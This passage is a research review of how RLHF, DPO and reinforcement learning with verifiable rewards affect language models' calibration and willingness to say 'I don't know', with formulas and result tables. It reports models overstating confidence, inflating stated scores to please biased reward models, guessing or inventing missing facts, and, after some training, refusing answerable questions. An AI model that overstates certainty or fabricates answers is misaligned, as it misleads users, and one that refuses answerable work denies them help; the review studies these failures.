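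### A change of answer or a change of format

Some of the apparent change in confidence may concern how a model phrases its reply. He, Cui and colleagues, in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), distinguish answer uncertainty, which concerns the choice among the options, from format uncertainty, which concerns whether the reply opens with a choice at all. A model might begin "(A)" or "Let's think step by step". If $F$ stands for opening with a choice, the probability of seeing "(A)" first is

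$$p(\text{A} \mid x) = p(F \mid x)\; p(\text{A} \mid x, F).$$

Suppose a base model starts its response with one of the answer options 40% of the time, and picks A in 70% of those cases. The raw probability of A is then 0.28. If tuning makes the model start with an option 95% of the time, the raw probability of A rises to 0.67, even though the model's preference for A over the other options hasn't changed. Dividing by the total probability of all the options removes this effect and gives 0.70 both before and after tuning.

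He et al. found that tuned models differ from base models both in their uncertainty about the answer and in their preference for opening with a letter. They then fine-tuned models under artificial alignment schemes to separate the two effects, and concluded that the change in answer uncertainty is one reason for the overconfidence. The preference for opening with a letter therefore cannot account for all of it, and a full explanation has to include why models concentrate their probability on one option. He et al.'s framework assumes that a base model's answer uncertainty is well calibrated, which fits GPT-4 but not every base model.

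### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace this concentration to the way models learn from pairs of answers. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one. Preference collapse means that the model favours $y_w$ more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

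Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and $P$ is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two long answers. A model that gives them probabilities of 3 and 2 in a billion matches that split. If tuning changes these to 5.9 and 0.1 in a billion, the first answer's share of their combined probability rises from 0.6 to 0.98, and the model's probabilities barely reflect the preference of the other 40%.

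The standard RLHF objective can produce exactly this result. It maximizes the expected reward $r$ minus a penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best solution makes $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Reward models usually treat the difference in reward between two answers as the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so

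$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO aims at the same solution. If the starting model favours neither answer, the tuned model splits its probability as follows.

| Share of people preferring $y_w$ | Model's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
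| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the split in human preferences. Developers often use values near 0.1 for DPO, which turn even a modest majority preference into near-certainty. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the actual ratios may be less extreme.

A model that always writes the more popular of two poems makes no factual error, because the choice is a matter of taste. Xiao and colleagues propose that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions. The model concentrates its probability on one of the letters A to D, whether or not it is right, and so becomes overconfident on the questions it gets wrong. They divide each letter's probability by the total for all four, so a change in format cannot explain the overconfidence they measured.

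Their evidence for the carry-over is indirect. They show that four preference-tuned models are overconfident on exam questions, but not that the models with the strongest collapse on pairs are the most overconfident on letters. They also chose these models partly for their poor calibration. The official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used Tülu, a version with different post-training. Selecting poorly calibrated models makes sense for testing repairs, but the results are weak support for their claim that the problem is universal.

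### When can calibration be restored?

Xiao and colleagues also ask whether a model can regain its calibration without losing accuracy. They define a target model $\pi^*$ as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. A model less accurate than $\pi^*$ is in the "calibratable" regime, where perfect calibration is possible without losing accuracy. A model more accurate than $\pi^*$ is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where ECE must be above zero by the definition of $\pi^*$.

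The theory measures how far a model's probabilities $\hat{p}$ are from the target's $p^*$ over $k$ options:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p_j^*(x) - \hat{p}_j(x)\bigr|.$$

This target calibration error is never smaller than the classwise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all the options. For every level of accuracy, some model exists with

$$\text{TCE} \le 2\,\bigl|\text{ACC}(\pi^*) - \text{ACC}(\pi)\bigr|.$$

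For instance, if the target is right 60% of the time, some model with 50% accuracy has a classwise ECE of at most 0.20. Other models with that accuracy can exceed this bound, and Xiao and colleagues describe those that do as poorly trained. They also prove that the TCE is at least $C\,|\text{ACC}(\pi^*) - \text{ACC}(\pi)|$, where $C$ is an unknown constant between 0 and 1. This does not set a minimum for the ECE, which can be smaller than the TCE.

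The boundary between the regimes is hard to use because nobody knows the target accuracy for a real model. The boundary also depends on which changes to the model are allowed. Any model, however accurate, can bring the ECE of its chosen answers to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence, as in the first section's example. The upper regime therefore describes what fine-tuning tends to produce more than what recalibration can achieve.

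### Testing the repair

For models in the calibratable regime, ordinary SFT on exam questions repairs calibration. The loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the letter of the correct answer. The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the correct letter a probability of only 1%, but 0.5 when it gives that letter 60%, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference here.

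Xiao and colleagues call this calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). They trained the models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, the medical exam set MedMCQA and the school science set OpenBookQA. They then tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training. The table gives the ECE for the chosen answer, first on the training sources and then on ARC-Challenge.

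| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tülu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

The study's main result, a fall in ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, applies only to questions from the sources used in training. CFT also helped on ARC, but temperature scaling, which changes no weights, did slightly better there for two of the four models. ARC is an easy test of transfer because, like OpenBookQA, it consists of multiple-choice science questions. The study did not test free-text answers, but it found that the tuned models kept roughly the same conversational quality, as judged by GPT-4 and similar models.

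Label smoothing reduced the Tülu model's ECE only to 0.190, which is puzzling. If it used the same questions as CFT, its softer training target should not have left the model so much more overconfident than CFT did.

A second version of the repair also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy and, according to Xiao and colleagues, moves the model into the non-calibratable regime, so they add a calibration penalty. At each round, the algorithm sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer and computes the accuracy in each bin. The penalty pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. ECE on the trained sources was between 0.047 and 0.099, worse than with CFT for every model.

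The accuracy gains in this version look suspicious. After training on just 3,000 questions, Olmo2-7B rose from 62.1% to 85.1% on the sources it was trained on, about what GPT-4 scored on MMLU alone. It gained less than five points on ARC. Some overlap between the training and test questions would explain the difference. If there was overlap, part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and calibration would reflect memorized answers.

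### Reward models that favour high confidence

Preference collapse concerns token probabilities. For verbalized confidence, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more direct cause in the reward model. They added confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. When one copy of an answer had a random score from 7 to 10 and another copy had a score from 0 to 3, the reward models clearly preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the good answers had low scores and the bad ones had high scores, the models chose the bad answers much more often.

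The test used numerical confidence ratings, so it does not show that reward models also favour assertive wording. Still, a model trained with such rewards can get a higher reward by stating a confidence of 9 rather than 2, whatever the quality of its answer.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with random confidence scores attached. Writing $R(y, h)$ and $R(y, l)$ for the reward when answer $y$ carries a high or a low score, it minimizes

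$$-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_w,h)-R(y_w,l)\bigr) + \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_l,l)-R(y_l,h)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. High confidence now earns more on preferred answers and less on rejected ones.

PPO-C does not change the reward model. It removes the confidence score, computes the reward $\hat{r}$ for the answer itself, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards. If the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 is $s$, the adjustment is $\gamma = 0.5\,|\hat{r}|\,(s-0.5)$. The algorithm adds $\gamma$ to rewards at or above the average and subtracts it from those below. For an answer with a reward of 2 and a stated confidence of 0.9, the adjusted reward is 2.4 if the original reward is at or above the average and 1.6 if it is below. With a stated confidence of 0.1, these results are reversed. PPO-C uses an above-average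 reward as a proxy for correctness, so a persuasive wrong answer can still receive a bonus for confidence.

The table shows averages over six test sets for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. One of the test sets is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model answered correctly only 10% to 12% of the time.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
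| PPO, no prompts asking for confidence | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.8% | 0.390 | 0.545 |

Both corrections reduced ECE without hurting accuracy or conversational quality. On GSM8K with reasoning, PPO-M reached an ECE of 0.191, compared with 0.255 for PPO with the same prompts and the uncorrected reward model. A DPO version more than halved ECE on three of the six test sets. But an average ECE of 0.375 is still very poor, and an AUROC of 0.556 means the stated confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

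Models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* placed identical answers in either the model's turn or the user's. On average, confidence given as a percentage was 18 points higher in the model's turn, and confidence given in words, converted to the same scale, was 27 points higher. Biased reward models might contribute, since they score the confidence a model expresses in its own answers, but the study did not test that explanation.

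The same study found that verbalized confidence was worse calibrated after instruction tuning in all six models, whereas Proskurina and colleagues found improvement in six of nine comparisons. The questions differed, because models in this study were asked for their confidence in each of the four options in turn, only one of which was correct, rather than only in their chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.713 under this test, which implies that it stated roughly 96% confidence in every option, including the three wrong ones. A model can therefore state reasonable confidence in its usual answers and still state high confidence in almost any answer presented as its own.

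### Did the overconfidence spread, or did training reward it?

Leng and colleagues ran one version of PPO on 20,480 prompts that never asked for a confidence score, so any change in stated confidence was a side effect. If the model was overconfident throughout, as the high ECE suggests, adding ECE to accuracy gives its average stated confidence, which was about 94% after SFT and 95% after PPO. ECE fell slightly because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

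In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score, and the same biased reward model judged the replies. The trained model learned to state the maximum nearly every time, so average confidence reached about 99.7% and AUROC fell almost to chance. Most of the overconfidence was already there after SFT, when average confidence was about 95%. The reward directly caused the further rise, which carried over to test questions on science, law and medicine.

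Leng and colleagues' results are mixed, although they write that plain PPO makes calibration worse than SFT alone. Across both models, six test sets and two ways of prompting, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Their comparison of released models on CommonsenseQA showed a clear shift towards high confidence scores after RLHF, but those models had longer and less controlled training.

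The reward model's bias also seems to be a side effect of its training. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward model had probably never learned how to interpret them. It may have extended a general tendency to favor assured answers to the confidence score at the end of each response.

Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so their token-probability results are direct effects. The overconfidence of GPT-4 and of the four models Xiao and colleagues studied looks more like spillover, since people mostly compare whole replies and not single answer letters. But it would count as spillover only if the post-training data contained few exam questions, and OpenAI did not publish its data.

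Zhu and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They preference-tuned models on general instructions, measured calibration elsewhere, and found no significant extra harm. Plain PPO also had only a small effect on stated confidence, so the case for spillover from preference tuning is weaker than GPT-4's plots suggest. However, both experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and neither tested whether a stronger push towards preferred answers, such as a smaller β, would affect calibration more widely.

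## Why do models trained to reason abstain less?

RLVR uses an automatic checker, so it avoids the biased reward models described in the previous section. Developers use it mainly to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on 20 models in 2025 and found that reasoning models abstain less often, even though working through a problem should help a model detect that a fact is missing.

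### How far abstention fell

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, omit a necessary fact, or leave unclear what the user wants. For math and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from three existing tests and deleted everything before the final question, so a word problem might consist only of "How many apples are left?"

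The before-and-after comparison covered two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were made from. F1 also fell, so any gain in precision did not make up for the lost abstentions. Abstention dropped even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on answerable questions. When a problem was incomplete, s1.1 sometimes made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem.

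Kirichenko and colleagues measured the automatic judge's 88% accuracy on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, so that figure may not hold for reasoning models. Still, the judge's errors would have to differ greatly between the two kinds of model to produce a gap of this size.

Longer reasoning did not make s1.1 abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted the model after 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. With more reasoning, accuracy rose, while abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete problems and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable mathematical word problems. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Part of the trend may come from the method, since a model interrupted early may have no answer to give yet.

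A system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention raised abstention recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, without a significant loss of precision. The reasoning models also expressed doubt more often in their reasoning traces than in their final answers. Both results suggest that the reasoning models had not simply lost the ability to detect when they should abstain.

### Reinforcement learning is not the only cause

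The Tülu 3 checkpoints show how each stage of training changed abstention. Starting from a Llama 3.1 base model, SFT and then DPO raised abstention recall on most kinds of question. But recall dropped sharply during SFT on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. Recall then fell in the last stage, which was RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 70-billion-parameter version. This is their best evidence that RLVR itself reduces abstention, because each checkpoint differs from the previous one by a single stage.

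The 24% drop needs a different explanation, because developers made both of those reasoning models by SFT on reasoning traces from other models. The distilled DeepSeek model, for example, learned to reproduce the output of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn by imitation to always answer, without ever being rewarded for it.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), compares the two methods more directly. It counts the factual questions each model left unanswered, then measures accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence on the questions that every model attempted.

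| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT on reasoning) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Among the Qwen models, almost all of the drop in unanswered questions came with SFT on reasoning traces, and the model trained by reinforcement learning had similar results. The 14-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern. However, DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen models from the base versions rather than the Instruct ones, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison. Part of the gap may reflect abstention that Qwen's own post-training added to the Instruct models.

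The distilled 32B model attempted 2,416 more questions than the Instruct model but was no more accurate on the questions both attempted. Even if it got 17.5% of the extra questions right, about 2,000 of its extra answers would be wrong. That rate is generous if the Instruct model had declined the harder questions.

Tu and colleagues call this "attempt inflation" and argue that it makes reasoning training look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. If it instead guesses on the 50 it declined and gets five right, its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, while its errors rise from zero to 45. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show an improvement. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of unattempted questions, accuracy on shared questions, and calibration alongside every accuracy figure.

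### Why guessing pays

The incentive behind this is simple enough to state exactly. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

while declining scores 0. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is only 1%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this for any such grading scheme and whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale on which admitting ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

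They propose that tests announce a confidence threshold $t$ and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it should be 3 points, although the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

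Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss benchmarks, which influence models indirectly because developers prefer models that score well. RLVR uses the same scoring to update the weights directly. GRPO, for instance, samples several responses to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model gives eight responses, of which three are right, three are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.375, so each right answer scores 0.625 above the average and each of the other five responses scores 0.375 below it. The update therefore makes both the wrong answers and "I don't know" less likely.

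If none of the eight responses is right, every reward equals the average and the comparison gives no signal. Training on problems far beyond the model's ability therefore doesn't encourage it to decline to answer.

By the same reasoning, the reward does not favour guessing on a question with no answer, because a guess and "I don't know" would both earn 0. But ordinary RLVR includes few or no such questions, so a model's response to one is extrapolated from problems that always had an answer, where declining never earned a reward.

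### What a few unanswerable problems changed

Shi and colleagues, whose "hallucination tax" study opened the first section, tested whether a different mix of training problems would change how a model extrapolates. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged 87% of the edits sound. For every problem, the team prompted the model being trained to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

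The reward for a response $y$ to a problem $x$ was then

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ has an answer and } y \text{ gives it,}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ has no answer and } y \text{ is "I don't know",}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table compares two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training, one on answerable problems only and one with 10% of them replaced by unanswerable versions.

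| Test | Measure | Answerable only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | Refusals | 8% | 85% |
| SelfAware (factual questions) | Refusals | 9% | 99% |
| Spoiled competition problems | Refusals | 2% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| AMC23 | Accuracy | 57% | 50% |

Before any of this training, the model refused 30% of the UMWP questions. Training on the unanswerable problems therefore made it much more likely to refuse than it was originally, rather than only restoring its earlier ability.

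The loss of accuracy was usually small but fairly consistent. Across four models and five mathematics tests, accuracy was lower with the unanswerable problems in 14 of 20 comparisons and higher in one. The largest losses were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a fall of seven points is about three problems.

The mix matters because of how the reward works. Let $q$ be the model's estimate of the chance that a problem has no answer, and let $p$ be its chance of solving the problem if it has an answer. On average, declining earns $q$ and answering earns $(1-q)p$.

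| Type of problem | $q$ | $p$ | Reward for declining | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Suspicious | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Very hard but sound | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The last row shows how this reward can lead a model to refuse problems that do have answers. Raising the share of unanswerable problems raises $q$ for every problem the model cannot clearly classify, which makes declining more attractive. This fits the results Shi and colleagues got when they varied that share. A share of 1% had little effect, and the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused reliably only when the share reached 30%. At 50%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%.

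The 99% refusal rate on SelfAware is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Because all the answerable tests were mathematical, Shi and colleagues did not measure whether the model also refused factual questions it could have answered. The original SelfAware set includes answerable questions, so they could easily have checked this. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every non-mathematical question would have done just as well on this test. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a later study that trains models to abstain, also reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions.

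### A habit that spreads

Training on mathematics could reduce abstention on factual questions in two ways. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites weights that the old behaviour depended on, as a side effect unrelated to what the training rewards. The other is that the model learns a general policy, such as "always give an answer", and applies it to questions of every kind. In that case, the reward determines whether the model abstains more or less.

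Shi and colleagues' results favour the explanation that the model learned a policy in training and applied it beyond mathematics. Neither copy of the model saw a factual question in training, yet replacing a tenth of the mathematics problems with other mathematics problems raised refusals on SelfAware from 9% to 99%. This replacement should not have reversed the effect if the mathematics had merely overwritten what the model needed to decline factual questions. Even if the model refused too much, over-refusal would also be a policy that spread beyond mathematics.

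Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar transfer with a different reward. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" scored $c$, a value in between. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded $c$. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with five values of $c$, each paired with a prompt instruction. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses.

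On AbstentionBench, the model's average F1 was 0.472 with the instruction for $c = 0.2$ and 0.677 with the instruction for $c = 0.8$. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model had learned from mathematics how cautious to be under each instruction, and it applied this to medicine, history and moral questions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had different post-training, scored 0.590.

The F1 of 0.677 does not by itself show good judgment, since a model that refuses everything can score about as well. The results on AIME, a mathematics competition, are more convincing. Errors fell from 79.1% with the boldest instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem under the boldest instruction, the share of its answers that were right rose from about a fifth to about two-thirds.

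Adding credit for "I don't know" to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is risky, however. With $c = 0.4$, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to decline every training problem. Early in training, a model that solves fewer than 40% of its problems earns more by declining than by trying. Once it always declines, it produces no correct answers for the training to reinforce. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximizing

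$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_E$ that of a wrong one. The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so the pressure to solve problems never disappears. A reward can also affect abstention without mentioning it: *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) links rewards for efficient reasoning to better abstention.

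This evidence doesn't rule out some forgetting. We can't tell whether forgetting caused the drop on questions with missing context during Tülu's SFT stage, because nobody repeated that stage with different data.

### Better calibrated but less willing to decline

Other evidence seems to contradict these findings. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder exam questions. Each model answered and then placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on all the calibration measures, including AUROC.

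That count may overstate the evidence, because the paper's main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every test. Two different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set is probably a copying error. The other four models still show the same trend on most tests.

Yoon and colleagues trace the improvement to the reasoning itself. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042 on the trivia set TriviaQA. When they edited its reasoning to remove alternatives and retraced steps, ECE rose to 0.161. Without any reasoning it was 0.150, slightly worse than the 0.129 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which did reason briefly. Showing the ordinary model GLM-4-32B three examples of long reasoning cut its ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 without any training. The benefit seems to come more from considering alternatives before answering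 than from better-calibrated weights. Making a model reason for longer did not reliably help, which agrees with the AbstentionBench results.

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions were. Yoon et al. and Tu et al. both included the same two Qwen models, but they asked for confidence in different ways.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, accuracy / ECE | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, accuracy / ECE |
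|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.8% / 0.129 | 72.7% / 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | 51.7% / 0.297 | 49.1% / 0.195 |
| Factual questions used by Tu and colleagues | 17.4% / 0.591 | 17.5% / 0.640 |

The reasoning model was better calibrated on the two easier sets and worse on the hardest. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 69% on NonambigQA and 81% on the questions it usually got wrong. Yoon and colleagues noticed that it rarely stated a confidence below 55%. Such a model can look well calibrated when it is right about 70% of the time, but it rarely states a confidence low enough for questions it can hardly ever answer, of which unanswerable questions are the extreme case.

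The studies differ more in what they measured. Yoon and colleagues tested how well a model rates its confidence in an answer it has to give, using only questions that had answers. AbstentionBench tests whether the model answers at all. RLVR that scores only the final answer does not penalize low stated confidence, so a model can become less likely to decline questions and still report doubt when prompted.

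Between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the number of unattempted questions fell from 480 to 81, while ECE on shared questions improved from 0.496 to 0.317. Accuracy rose by seven points, which accounts for part of the improvement in ECE. If both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence also fell, from about 77% to 66%. R1 is safer for someone who sees the stated confidence and acts on it, but someone who sees only the answer gets more guesses.

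### Do current models still guess?

The 2025 findings no longer describe reasoning models as a group, although some recent models still largely fit them. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all at high reasoning effort, in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026). They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They asked each model every question three times with the right answer among the options and three times with a wrong option in its place.

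The last column of the table shows the share of answered questions that a model got right when the correct option was available. These values are estimates calculated from the study's other figures.

| Model | Declined, right answer present | Declined, right answer removed | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
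| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |

Two of the OpenAI models almost never declined, although they got more than 40% of the answerable questions wrong. A third, Astra, declined most of them. Models that reason at length can therefore abstain at almost any rate, and how developers train and reward them probably matters more. The study didn't include versions of these models without reasoning training, so it can't show whether that training lowered abstention in any of them.

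Wilcox and colleagues count every refusal as false when the right answer is available, but a model that doesn't know the answer should decline. Astra may have declined for this reason, since it was right about 92% of the time when it answered. It may also know more than the others and decline too readily. Sonnet 5 declined nearly half the questions and was no more accurate on the rest than the Gemini models, which answered almost every question.

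All eight models were poor at detecting that the right answer was missing. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. When the right option was available, Astra chose it in about 34% of its responses. If Astra had abstained in all of those cases once the option was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by 11. Some of those correct choices may have been guesses or made by ruling out other options. Another model wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

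Results on other tests vary just as much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, often enough to limit their usefulness. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gives models conflicting evidence from different media, such as sound and images. Reasoning step by step brought abstention closer to human judgments in eight of ten models, though every model still declined too rarely when the evidence truly conflicted.

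Guessing has also persisted in at least one model with record scores. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy in April 2026, the highest of any model to that point, on *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a factual benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses. On nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If those figures are right, it declined only about one question in twenty overall.

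## What does multi-task learning research say about tasks that harm each other?

In the earlier cases, training on one kind of task changed a model's confidence on another, or how often it declined to answer. Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one network on several tasks at once, have long studied how tasks harm each other. They work mostly with images, translation and robotics, and measure accuracy or loss rather than confidence. But their account of what a training update does applies to any smooth measure of error, including the Brier score.

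### Harm compared with what?

Negative transfer needs a baseline. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace the first experiments to 2005 and give a formal definition. Let $\epsilon_B(A,B)$ be the test error on task B of a model that learned from the data for both tasks, and $\epsilon_B(B)$ the error of a model that learned in the same way from B's data alone. The negative transfer gap is

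$$\text{NTG} = \epsilon_B(A,B) - \epsilon_B(B),$$

and transfer is negative when the gap is above zero.

Measuring negative transfer therefore requires two models, one trained jointly and one trained on task B alone. Suppose the joint model's accuracy on B rises from 50% to 70%, while the model trained on B alone reaches 80%. The negative transfer is ten percentage points, even though the joint model improved on B throughout training.

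In targeted fine-tuning, the developer trains only on task A, so the comparison is instead between performance on task B before and after training. Findings about joint training apply only partly here, because joint training keeps correcting the weights with examples from B, and fine-tuning on A alone does not.

### What a step on task A does to task B

The gradient $g_A$ lists the slope of task A's loss with respect to every weight. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient, to $\theta - \eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A Taylor expansion gives the effect on B's loss:

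$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_A^\top H_B\, g_A.$$

The first term depends on the inner product of the two gradients. A small step on A lowers B's loss when this product is positive and raises it when the product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. The second term measures how sharply B's loss curves along the step, where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of B's loss.

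Because the curvature term shrinks with the square of the step size, the inner product dominates when steps are small enough. The two terms are equally large at

$$\eta = \frac{2\,|g_A \cdot g_B|}{|g_A^\top H_B\, g_A|}.$$

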